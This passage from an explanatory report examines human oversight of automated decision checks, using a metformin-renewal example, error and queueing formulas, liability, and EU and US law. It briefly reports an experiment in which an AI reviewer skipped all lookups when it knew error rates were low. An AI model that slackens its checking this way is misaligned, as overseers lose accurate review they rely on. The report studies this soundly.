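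The ACAS X team had already found this behaviour in simulations and was correcting it. Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification of ACAS X, because it covers only the points in the table, not the values the system calculates between them. A later paper, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021), allows the other pilot to make independent and possibly unhelpful decisions. It proves conditions under which a safe response always exists, but no such guarantee is possible if the other aircraft is more agile.

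The best time to doubt a machine's advice is before the flight, when engineers can spend eight days examining it. A pilot with 36 seconds left can't repeat that work. Pilots can therefore have good reason to follow the machine, as Überlingen seems to show, even though ACAS X seems to show that its advice can't simply be trusted. The people who make a machine's instructions binding have a duty to search for bad advice first, and to leave an exception for dangers the machine can't detect.

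### Who prevails

If a decision can safely wait, either the person or the program should be able to stop it. A pharmacist worried about a patient can hold a renewal that the program allows, without having to prove the program wrong. If the program blocks a renewal, the block stands until someone corrects the facts or makes a permitted override.

If a decision can't wait, the organisation has to choose in advance which side prevails in a disagreement and train everyone to follow that choice. It should choose the side with the better information in the time available. For an imminent collision, that is usually the aircraft's collision-avoidance system (TCAS). During a cardiac arrest, a hospital might let the team leader overrule a dosing check, because the leader can see the patient and nobody has time for a second opinion.

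Correcting a wrong fact or a faulty rule resolves many disagreements without an override. Overrides are for the remaining cases, where the facts are right and the rule is generally sound but doesn't suit a particular patient.

Rules can be divided by what it takes to override them.

| Type of rule | Example | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| One person may override it | Metformin needs special justification when eGFR is between 30 and 45 | The pharmacist records why the benefit outweighs the risk |
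| A second person must agree | A dose is above the normal maximum | Another qualified clinician, who didn't propose the dose, examines the case and approves it |
| Nobody may override it | The order and the medical record belong to different patients | Someone corrects the order or the record, and the check runs again |

The choice depends on how much harm a wrong override could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the patient can safely wait. The clinic could put the eGFR limit of 30 in the last group, because a patient whose kidneys have recovered can have a new blood test, and a few days without metformin should do little harm. Few rules belong in that group, because a rule that nobody can override has to give the right answer whenever its inputs are correct. Even the BFU's strict recommendation on TCAS let pilots refuse a command that would endanger the aircraft.

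### Which designs have real users

Some of these arrangements are already part of everyday work, while others exist only as software or proposals.

| Design | Experience so far |
|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | The Swedish mammography trial, in which at least one radiologist read every image |
| A person sees only flagged cases | Hospital medication alerts, most of which prescribers override |
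| Person and machine judge separately | The German mammography programme, which came close to this but wasn't a randomised trial |
| People set limits and audit later | Metere has built open-source software for AI agents and proposes a way to test it |
| Three-result rule | Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested it on synthetic cases and invented scenarios |
| Runtime assurance contract | Zabolotnii tested it on constructed software tasks, with the medication order only as an illustration |
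| Several AI models screen cases before a person | Zabolotnii and colleagues propose a framework |
| Pilots follow the collision-avoidance system | TCAS is in routine use, and its successor is entering service |

European airlines have been allowed to use ACAS Xa since 10 March 2025, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*. It is the only version of ACAS X that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, recognises as equivalent to the current TCAS in European airspace. Jeannin and colleagues counted unsafe advice from a much earlier development version, so their figures don't describe the system airlines can install today.

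## Calculating speed, workload and missed errors

To choose among these arrangements, a clinic needs to know how many mistakes each one would let through and how many hours of work it would take. One formula gives a first estimate of the mistakes:

missed errors = N × e × (1 − c × s) × (1 − h)

N is the number of decisions, e is the share that the AI system gets wrong, and c is the share of those errors that the rules cover. The check catches a share s of the covered errors, and reviewers catch a share h of the errors that remain.

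### A worked example with 10,000 renewals

Suppose the metformin clinic's AI system proposes 10,000 renewals and gets 5% of them (500) wrong. Assume also that the rules cover 60% of the errors, that the check catches 95% of those, and that reviewers working without the check catch 70% of all errors.

The check catches 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of the 500 errors, or 285, and misses 215. Reviewers alone miss 150. If reviewers also read everything the check has passed and still catch 70% of the errors there, about 65 remain. If they catch only 40%, 129 remain.

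For the workload, assume that the check wrongly flags 4% of the 9,500 correct renewals, which is 380, and that each review takes two minutes. Adding the 285 real errors gives 665 flags in total.

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Renewals reviewed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine check alone | 215 | 0 | 0 |
| Check, then people review only the flags | At least 215 | 665 | 22 |
| People review everything without the check | 150 | 10,000 | 333 |
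| Check, and people review everything (h = 70%) | 65 | 10,000 | 333 |
| Check, and people review everything (h = 40%) | 129 | 10,000 | 333 |

The figure in the second row is marked "at least" because the formula counts every flagged error as corrected, although a reviewer may approve one anyway. If reviewers corrected only 80% of the flagged errors, another 57 would get through.

Reviewing the flagged renewals takes a pharmacist less than five minutes per error found. Reading the 9,335 renewals that passed takes 311 more hours and finds between 86 and 151 errors, or about one every two to four hours. The clinic could also read only some of them. If a risk score placed half of the 215 missed errors in the riskiest tenth of these renewals, reading that tenth would take 31 hours and find 43 to 75 errors.

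### When people and the check miss the same errors

The combination beats reviewers alone only if the reviewers catch more than about 30% of the errors the check missed. At 30%, they would still miss 215 × 0.70, or about 150, errors, which is as many as they miss when working alone. So it matters a lot why h, the share they catch after the check, might fall below the 70% that the same people catch on their own.

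One reason is that the errors the check misses may also be hard for people to catch. In the worst case, all 150 errors that reviewers miss are among the 215 that the check misses, so the check catches nothing that reviewers would have missed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes this limit for AI systems that review AI-written code. If two checkers tend to miss the same errors, their joint miss rate approaches that of either one alone, instead of the product of their separate rates.

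Even then, the reviewers would catch the other 65 errors, or 30% of 215. Overlap by itself therefore can't make the combination worse than reviewers alone. The combination is worse only if pharmacists miss errors they would have caught without the check, for example because a pass makes them less careful.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that before adopting a language model, hospitals measure how often the model and their clinicians are wrong on the same cases. In their hypothetical example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%. The clinicians are therefore wrong in 20% of the cases the model gets wrong, about twice their overall rate. If the pharmacists' miss rate doubled in the same way, from 30% to 60%,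 h would be 40%.

Some cases are harder than others, whoever or whatever examines them, so different examiners tend to make errors on the same ones. Real evidence of these shared errors comes mostly from software. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 independently written versions of one program. Across a million tests each, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eminovic and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Berlin radiology simulation. With basic permissions only, all six AI agents made a serious error in three of the 48 scenarios, and none did in 21.

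Showing that errors are independent takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model unless the audit shows that shared errors are less than 1.2 times as common as independence predicts. At their example's error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass this test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

The other reason for a low h is that reviewers have less to find. In the worked example, 5% of all renewals are wrong, but only 2.3% of those that pass the check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked drafts against companies' statements. The reviewer knew the error rate and could look up the original figures. In 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, switching from none to nine somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. Nine lookups caught every planted error. The experiment is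 not direct evidence about people, but a pharmacist who knows the check has removed most errors has a similar reason to stop looking.

To watch for this, a clinic can compare how often reviewers override the machine with the machine's measured error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests this comparison on the principle that someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing. With h at 40%, pharmacists should reject about nine of every 1,000 renewals that pass. If they reject none, h is probably close to zero.

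### Coverage, wrong facts and false flags

Coverage matters more than the quality of the check. A perfect check (s = 100%) would still miss 200 errors in the example, only 15 fewer than before, because no rule covers them. Raising coverage from 60% to 70% would reduce the number of missed errors by about 48.

| Coverage | Missed by the check alone | Missed by both, h = 70% | Missed by both, h = 40% | h needed to beat reviewers alone |
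|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 358 | 107 | 215 | Above 58% |
| 60% | 215 | 65 | 129 | Above 30% |
| 90% | 73 | 22 | 44 | Any |

A simulation of US food assistance gave a similar result. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of spending. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal audit data to compare ways of checking cases before payment. In one, a risk score selects cases for staff to search for errors. In another, a language model flags specific discrepancies. The model could detect a wage copied wrongly from a payslip, but not a job the applicant never mentioned.

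Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above 6%, AI flags alone brought 19 below that level, risk scores alone 25, and the two together 26. The flags alone succeeded in only 14 when Chohlas-Wood narrowed the range of errors that the AI could detect, and in all 27 when the range was broader. The combination hardly changed, at 25 and 27, because staff still searched unflagged cases. Under the combination, the District of Columbia narrowly missed the target, partly because staff who had checked a flag didn't search the rest of that case.

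Risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. Some of that difference comes from Chohlas-Wood's assumptions that reviewers have an 80% chance of correcting a flagged error in five minutes, but only a 50% chance of finding errors in one part of an unflagged case in ten minutes. The combination still cost less in most jurisdictions when these values changed. Nobody has yet measured how well such flags work on real case files.

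Extraction errors can cause more missed errors than the formula predicts, because they can mislead both the check and the reviewer. Suppose a tenth of the 300 covered errors involve a wrong fact that hides the problem, like the 28 that became 82. The check's misses rise by 13%, from 215 to about 244. If the pharmacists see the same wrong facts and catch none of these 30 errors, but still catch 70% of the others, the number missed by both rises by almost half, from 65 to 94.

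Adding rules raises coverage but also adds false flags. If each rule wrongly flags 0.4% of correct renewals, ten independent rules flag about 4% and fifty flag about 18%. With fifty rules, the false flags alone would take 57 hours to review. Hospital laboratories have a similar problem when software releases normal test results automatically. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) reports that the software at a Turkish hospital released 71% of individual results but only 21% of sample tubes. The figure for tubes was presumably lower because one flagged test was enough to hold back a tube.

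### The harm of refusing or delaying treatment

The formula counts only wrong approvals. If nobody reviewed the flags and every block stood, the check in the example would stop 285 wrong renewals and refuse 380 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does at least a third more harm, on average, than a wrong refusal. The X-ray filter had a similar drawback, lowering recall by 1 to 9 percentage points for all seven models that Singh and colleagues tested.

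For metformin, even a correct refusal may be harmful. Lambourg, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stopping Versus Continuing Metformin in Patients With Advanced CKD*, studied 4,278 people in Scotland who were taking metformin when their eGFR fell below 30. They compared stopping within six months with continuing for at least that long. Estimated three-year survival was about 70% for those who continued and roughly seven percentage points lower for those who stopped.

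The study was observational. Before adjustment, the people who stopped had spent time in hospital about twice as often in the past year, which suggests that doctors tended to stop the drug in sicker patients. The researchers adjusted for this and many other differences but acknowledge that some may remain. One such study doesn't justify a clinic ignoring the FDA's limit. But the worked example counts every breach of the rule as an error, and if the rule is too strict, some of the "errors" that the check prevents are good decisions.

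Delay can also hurt patients who eventually get the right treatment. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, mentions an alert that was almost impossible to bypass and caused clinically important delays. A clinic should therefore count refused and delayed treatments as well as missed errors, and weight each by the harm it does for the particular drug.

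### Why waiting times rise so steeply

A pharmacist who can review 30 renewals an hour can't comfortably handle an average of 29. Sometimes several arrive at once, and the pharmacist needs spare time to clear the backlog.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who review AI output:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) / 2 × m

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and m is the average length of a review. The variability, v, is the variance of the review times divided by m². The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and join a single queue. With two-minute reviews and v = 1, the middle term equals 1 and the waits are as follows.

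| Renewals per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 29.7 | 99% | 198 minutes |

Increasing renewals from 27 an hour to 29.7 adds 10% to the work but makes the wait eleven times as long. At 29.7 an hour, the pharmacist is busy 99% of the time, which leaves 36 spare seconds an hour. At 30 an hour, there is no spare time and the queue grows without limit.

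Uneven review times lengthen the wait. Suppose nine renewals in ten take one minute, but the tenth takes eleven because the pharmacist phones the patient. The average is still two minutes, but v rises to 2.25, and the wait at 27 renewals an hour goes from 18 minutes to 29. The pharmacist would also learn about the vomiting from these calls, so the clinic should allow for them when it sets staffing levels.

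Congestion also affects missed errors. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the sensible response to a long queue is to check fewer AI outputs, and less thoroughly, because every minute spent on one case delays all the others. So h probably falls when the clinic is busy, and a value measured on a quiet afternoon will be too high for a busy Monday morning. Missed errors can also create extra work later. For an overloaded team, AI helps only if review plus expected rework takes less time than doing the task by hand.

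*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the cost of delay separately from the cost of review, and lets the delay cost grow faster as the queue lengthens. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses a simpler rule, under which human review fails if the expected wait is longer than the time left to undo the action. The organisation must then add reviewers, send them fewer cases or block the action by default.

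Laboratories have reported faster results after introducing automatic release. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes software at a Beijing hospital that released thyroid results that passed fixed rules and sent the rest to staff. About three quarters passed, and the median time to a result fell from 122 minutes to 89. Çinpolat found much smaller savings, of 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 for routine ones, and the share of late results fell from 6.4% to 5.8%. Both studies are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes could have contributed.

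Gao and colleagues also had 151 of the specimens that had passed during a trial run reviewed by senior staff, who found no mistakes. This result is reassuring, but a true error rate of about 2% could also produce it. The software passed 43,224 specimens in the next three months, and a 2% error rate would mean more than 860 mistakes among them.

### Comparing the assumptions with measured values

Researchers have measured something close to each input in the example, but in different settings.

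| Input | Assumed | Closest measurements |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate, e | 5% | Serious errors in 7% to 27% of simulated radiology tasks, depending on the agent (Eminovic and colleagues) |
| Share of errors the check catches, c × s | 57% | About 14% for fixed rules in the same simulation; 53% of planted data errors for a dosing program (Pétermann and colleagues) |
| Share caught by reviewers alone | 70% | 45% for the one expert compared with that program |
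| Share caught after a machine pass, h | 40% to 70% | 20% to 46% for radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion, in Dratsch's experiment |
| Correct decisions wrongly flagged | 4% | 17% for the dosing program |
| Time per review | 2 minutes | Under 5 to about 7.5 minutes in one US state's benefit checks, cited by Chohlas-Wood |

The 14% is the relative fall in serious errors when the researchers added the rules. Most of these values are less favourable than the assumptions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because several of the studies deliberately used difficult cases, but a clinic still shouldn't treat the worked example as typical.

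How the inputs behave together matters most, but there is little evidence on this. Pétermann and colleagues provide the closest evidence, because the program and the expert assessed the same simulated patients. Leaving out six cases that only the program could interpret, there were 36 planted errors. The reported percentages imply that the program found 19 and the expert 18. Depending on how much their misses overlapped, both could have missed the same 0 to 17 errors, with eight or nine expected if the misses were independent. The overlap was probably not complete, because the program blocked two cases with impossible dates in which the expert changed the dose. But the expert never saw the program's results, so the study can't show how a pass from the program changes what a person notices.

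A randomised trial with pharmacists has the opposite gap. *Impact of a Clinical Decision Support System on the Efficiency and Effectiveness* reports that pharmacists found 70% of the known drug problems in test cases with decision support and 50% without it. This benefit has at least two possible explanations. The software might catch 40% of the problems while the pharmacists still find half of the rest, or it might catch 70% while the pharmacists add nothing. Both leave 30% undetected, but only in the first case would the pharmacists still protect patients when the software fails.

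Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published a full breakdown of how many of its own cases clinicians and a language model both got right, how many only one got wrong and how many both got wrong. None of the studies in the table measured c, s and h for a formal check and its reviewers on the same decisions.

The missing measurement could reverse the result. Suppose a check catches 14% of the 500 errors, reviewers working alone would catch 50%, and reviewers who see a machine pass catch 30% of the errors that remain (h). Reviewers alone would miss 250 errors, and the combination would miss 301. The combination would do better than reviewers alone only if h were above 42%. These values come from unrelated tasks, so they aren't a forecast for any clinic, but none of the studies rules out this outcome.

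## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

Whatever arrangement the metformin clinic chooses, some wrong renewals will get through, and people will ask who is accountable. They may want someone to explain how the process reached the decision. Or they may want to know who has a duty to respond to the patient or a regulator and put things right, or who pays for the harm.

Liability for a decision is separate from the ability to explain it. An insurer can compensate a patient without anyone explaining what happened, and an engineer who fully explains a wrong decision may not owe the patient anything. A proof record and a human signature also serve different purposes.

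| Meaning of accountability | What a proof record contributes | What a human signature contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the decision | The facts, the rules and how the result follows from them | The approver's name, and the reasons only if the approver wrote them down |
| Answering for it | The names of the people who approved the rules, if the clinic recorded them | A person whom the patient, employer or regulator can question |
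| Paying for harm | Evidence of which step went wrong | Evidence that someone accepted the decision, although an employer or insurer often pays |

Solvers can help with the explanation. When some statements can't all be true together, many solvers can pick out a smaller group that already conflicts, called an unsatisfiable core. Suppose the patient with the mistyped result has forty facts on record. Under the clinic's one-line rule, the core needs only the eGFR of 82, the rule and the assumption that the renewal is not allowed. An investigator can then see that the renewal depended on one number. But the core doesn't show why the clinic trusted a number typed by hand.

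### Six possible faults behind one renewal

Suppose a pharmacist approved that renewal and the patient developed lactic acidosis. At least six people or organisations could be at fault.

| Who | What they did | What would put them at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the data | A clerk typed 82 instead of 28 | The clerk skipped a required second check |
| Rule author | Wrote a rule that accepts any recorded eGFR | The author knew that typing errors were common |
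| Approving expert | Approved the rule | The approval covered typed values as well as the threshold of 30 |
| Software maker | Built a screen that shows only the latest result | The maker knew that clinics typed results by hand |
| Reviewer | Approved the renewal in 15 seconds | The earlier results of 31 and 34 were on the screen, and there was time to read them |
| Institution | Had staff retype laboratory results and gave one pharmacist 200 renewals a day | Managers knew, or should have known, that mistakes would get through |

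More than one of them can be at fault, and small changes in the facts can change who is most to blame. Approving the renewal looks careless if the pharmacist had ten minutes and could see the earlier results, but if they had 15 seconds and saw only the 82, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the work.

Malpractice law may not assign liability to whoever is most to blame. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) explains that liability usually depends on whether a professional departed from the accepted standard of care, which courts establish with the help of expert witnesses. Pharmacists have such a standard, but people who write formal rules for clinics mostly don't, so a claim against the pharmacist is probably easier to argue.

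Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys a system more accurate than its doctors. Managers limit the doctors to reviewing its output, and give them more patients because reviewing is quick. The doctors soon accept whatever the system suggests. If a patient is harmed, several parties may share the liability, but the doctor risks bearing a larger share than their real influence warrants, which partly shields the manufacturer and the hospital.

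A formal check could make the reviewer's legal position worse. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that rule-based systems, whose logic a doctor can follow, differ little from older aids such as risk charts. A pharmacist who misses an error in an opaque model's output can say nobody could have seen it. That excuse is weaker when the screen listed the rule, the 82 and the two earlier results. Holding the pharmacist responsible seems fair only if the clinic also gave them time to read these details.

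In the EU, patients will find it easier to claim compensation from software makers. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A proof that a program meets its specification wouldn't settle such a claim, because the program could still be less safe than people are entitled to expect.

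### Why the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, developed the idea of the "moral crumple zone" that Kandikatla and Radeljić warn about. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest human absorbs the blame, even when that person had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and its makers.

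One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. A control-room light suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the blame fell on them. A pharmacist who sees "check passed" beside the mistyped 82 is in a similar position.

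Sometimes the person nearest the system is at fault, though not alone. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and they also criticised Uber's poor safety management. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

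There are still good reasons to keep a named clinician responsible. If no one person is responsible for the wrong renewal, all six parties can blame each other. The patient needs somebody who will listen and change the treatment, and a professional regulator can investigate a pharmacist but not a solver. Reviewers may also take more care if they expect to have to justify their decisions, although the experiments on wrong advice didn't test this.

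*Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop* (Price, 2024) adds that having a person involved can serve purposes besides accuracy. Patients may want someone who puts their interests above the system's efficiency, or may find it undignified for a machine to decide about them. Physicians may want to stay in control to protect their jobs and prestige. These purposes can conflict, and Price warns that this can easily go unnoticed unless designers and regulators plan for it.

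Elish's argument is most convincing as an objection to making the clinician take all the blame. The clinic can accept it and still name a clinician, because the best reason for naming one is to give someone the duty to answer. The pharmacist would respond to the patient and start the investigation, while blame would depend on what each person knew and could have changed. The clinic would pay by default, since it chose the workload and bought the software. A second named person should answer for the rules, because the pharmacist shouldn't have to defend a bad rule they can't change.

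### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

None of the laws and guidance described here makes an exception for formal verification, so a proof can't replace a person where they require one. But they differ a great deal in when they require a person.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it.

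Oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which doesn't mean that somebody has to approve every decision. A benefits office could therefore argue that verified decisions may take effect without individual review, as long as trained staff monitor them and can step in. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

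Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

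One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. A clinic will have to work out mostly for itself how much oversight is enough.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

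The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the metformin clinic let its program refuse renewals by itself, it would probably need each patient's explicit consent and a pharmacist for refused patients to turn to. Proving that a refusal followed the rules wouldn't change this, because the decision would still be automated.

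Adding a signature may not change it either. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court (CJEU) heard the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The National Law Review reports that the court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Article 22 therefore binds the agency as well as the lender.

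The case concerned two separate companies, but its reasoning could also apply to a clinic whose pharmacists almost always follow the program's verdict. Guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 support this reading. They require meaningful human involvement, rather than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A clinic could show that its review is meaningful by recording how often pharmacists disagree with the program and how many planted errors they catch.

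The GDPR also limits what counts as an explanation. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people can ask which procedure and principles were actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not an adequate answer. A raw solver log would probably be inadequate too. An explanation such as "We refused because your last kidney result was 28 and our limit is 30" should be much better.

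Article 22 could still change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a position for negotiations about amending the GDPR. The existing article applies until those negotiations produce a law.

### Clinical software and insurance decisions in the United States

In the US, a developer first has to ask whether the software counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from January, explains when software that advises clinicians does not. It has to meet four conditions:

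1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its advice independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that software meet the last condition by describing its logic in plain language and showing the patient's relevant facts, including missing or unexpected values. A formal check that lists the rule and facts it used is well suited to this. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

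A program that warns a pharmacist about a low eGFR would probably meet all four conditions. One that renews prescriptions by itself would not, however good its proofs, because no professional makes the decision. It could still be legal as a medical device. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the images, based on a study of 900 patients rather than a formal proof. State law may separately require a licensed prescriber, a requirement Utah has partly waived for a trial of automated renewals.

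The fourth condition concerns what the software lets clinicians do, but they may not do it. Price made this criticism of the FDA's earlier 2022 guidance, which assumed that clinicians had the time, training and inclination to evaluate each recommendation. It also required software to offer several options, so that clinicians would have to choose. Price doubted that this would help, since a busy clinician can take the first one.

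Developers also complained that the requirement made them invent choices even when guidelines pointed to a single treatment, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). The FDA now says it won't enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That seems sensible, because more time would help the reviewer more than a list of artificial options.

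California has the clearest requirement for a human decision. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed professional may decide that, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer therefore can't reject a claim solely because a solver has proved that the claim breaks the policy's rules.

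The ban lists denials, delays and changes but not approvals, so insurers may be able to approve care automatically. That would suit medical insurance, where a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. A wrong approval for metformin can injure the patient, so the clinic shouldn't divide decisions this way.

Requiring a signature does not ensure that the signer considers the decision. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US insurer, had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. If the figure is right, a doctor's name on a rejection was almost no evidence that a doctor had considered the claim.

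### Robodebt and the correct execution of an unlawful rule

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments that it believed people had received by mistake. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only annual or other longer-term figures, so where people didn't supply details, the scheme spread their earnings evenly:

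assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. They earned nothing while on benefits, but the formula gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so under the scheme they would appear to have hidden earnings and to owe money.

The arithmetic was correct. If engineers had used the formula as the specification, a solver would have confirmed many of the debts, and a proof about the program would have ruled out coding mistakes. But the law required evidence of what people had actually earned, which an average doesn't provide. Lawyers in one of the responsible departments had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began. A specification based on the statute would have required each fortnight's income and left most of these cases undecided.

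In 2021, a federal judge approving a settlement found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected around A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had expected the scheme to save more than A$4.7 billion, but the commission estimated a net loss of about A$565 million. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt claims.

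Nobody could defend these debts by showing that the computer had followed its instructions. The government repaid the money, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Holding people accountable for the scheme took longer than correcting it, partly because responsibility was spread across ministers, two departments and their lawyers. The commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. An agency that uses formal verification can more easily open its rules to experts because it already has them in an exact form. It should publish the legal advice on those rules with them, or at least record who gave the advice.

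### What the record should contain

A useful record lets someone who wasn't there work out what happened and who could have prevented it. The record for the renewal with the mistyped result might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input facts and their sources | eGFR 82, typed by hand on 3 March; earlier results 31 and 34, sent directly by the laboratory |
| Rule version | Metformin rules, version 4, with the source guideline and the approvers' names |
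| Solver result | Allowed, because 82 is at least 30; name and version of the solver |
| Not checked | Symptoms; whether the 82 matches the laboratory's report |
| Reviewer | The pharmacist's name and role, and what the screen displayed |
| Time spent | 15 seconds, on the 140th renewal of the day |
| Outcome | Approved at 15:42 and sent to the pharmacy |
| Reason for any override | None, because the pharmacist agreed with the check |

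Recording the source of each fact matters as much as recording the fact itself. Without the note "typed by hand", an investigator would see a correct proof and a normal kidney result, and might conclude that the patient had been unlucky. The recorded facts and rule version should also be complete enough for someone to rerun the check and get the same result. If the result differs, either the record is incomplete or someone has changed it.

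The clinic should record what the pharmacist saw, because it is unfair to blame someone for missing a number that was two screens away. If nobody reviewed a renewal, the clinic should record that instead of entering the name of whoever was on duty. Otherwise it creates a moral crumple zone by default, in which staff take the blame for failures they had little control over.

The time spent on a single review is easy to misread, because a pharmacist may leave a case open during lunch or need only five seconds to stop an obviously dangerous renewal. Review times are more useful when compared across many cases. A median of 15 seconds for a review that should include two earlier results suggests that the clinic has set an impossible workload, and managers should have to answer for that.

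One sentence is enough to explain an override, but it should name the fact or rule that the reviewer disputes, such as "the result of 28 dates from an acute illness; repeat test on 9 March was 52". If reviewers choose from a menu with "clinically appropriate" as its first option, many will give that same reason, and the clinic won't learn which rules are wrong.

People who fear blame may be tempted to edit the record afterwards. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) proposes a log that would reveal tampering. It would store the inputs, the exact version and section of each guideline, and the steps of the reasoning. It would also record every update to the medical knowledge behind the system, so an auditor could see what the system relied on at the time. Nobody has built or tested the design.

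A common way to make tampering with a log detectable is to give each entry a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry then invalidates every later code. Alu and Oluwadare also discuss blockchains, which spread copies of the log across many computers, but note that public ones can be too slow for clinical work. A clinic could get most of the benefit by regularly sending the latest code to an outside body. These methods don't prevent false entries, such as the mistyped 82, from being recorded in the first place.

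The clinic also has to decide how long to keep the records. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, organisations that use such systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is too short for malpractice claims, because a patient may not discover the harm until years later. It would be safer to keep each record as long as the medical notes it refers to, with the same limits on who can read it.

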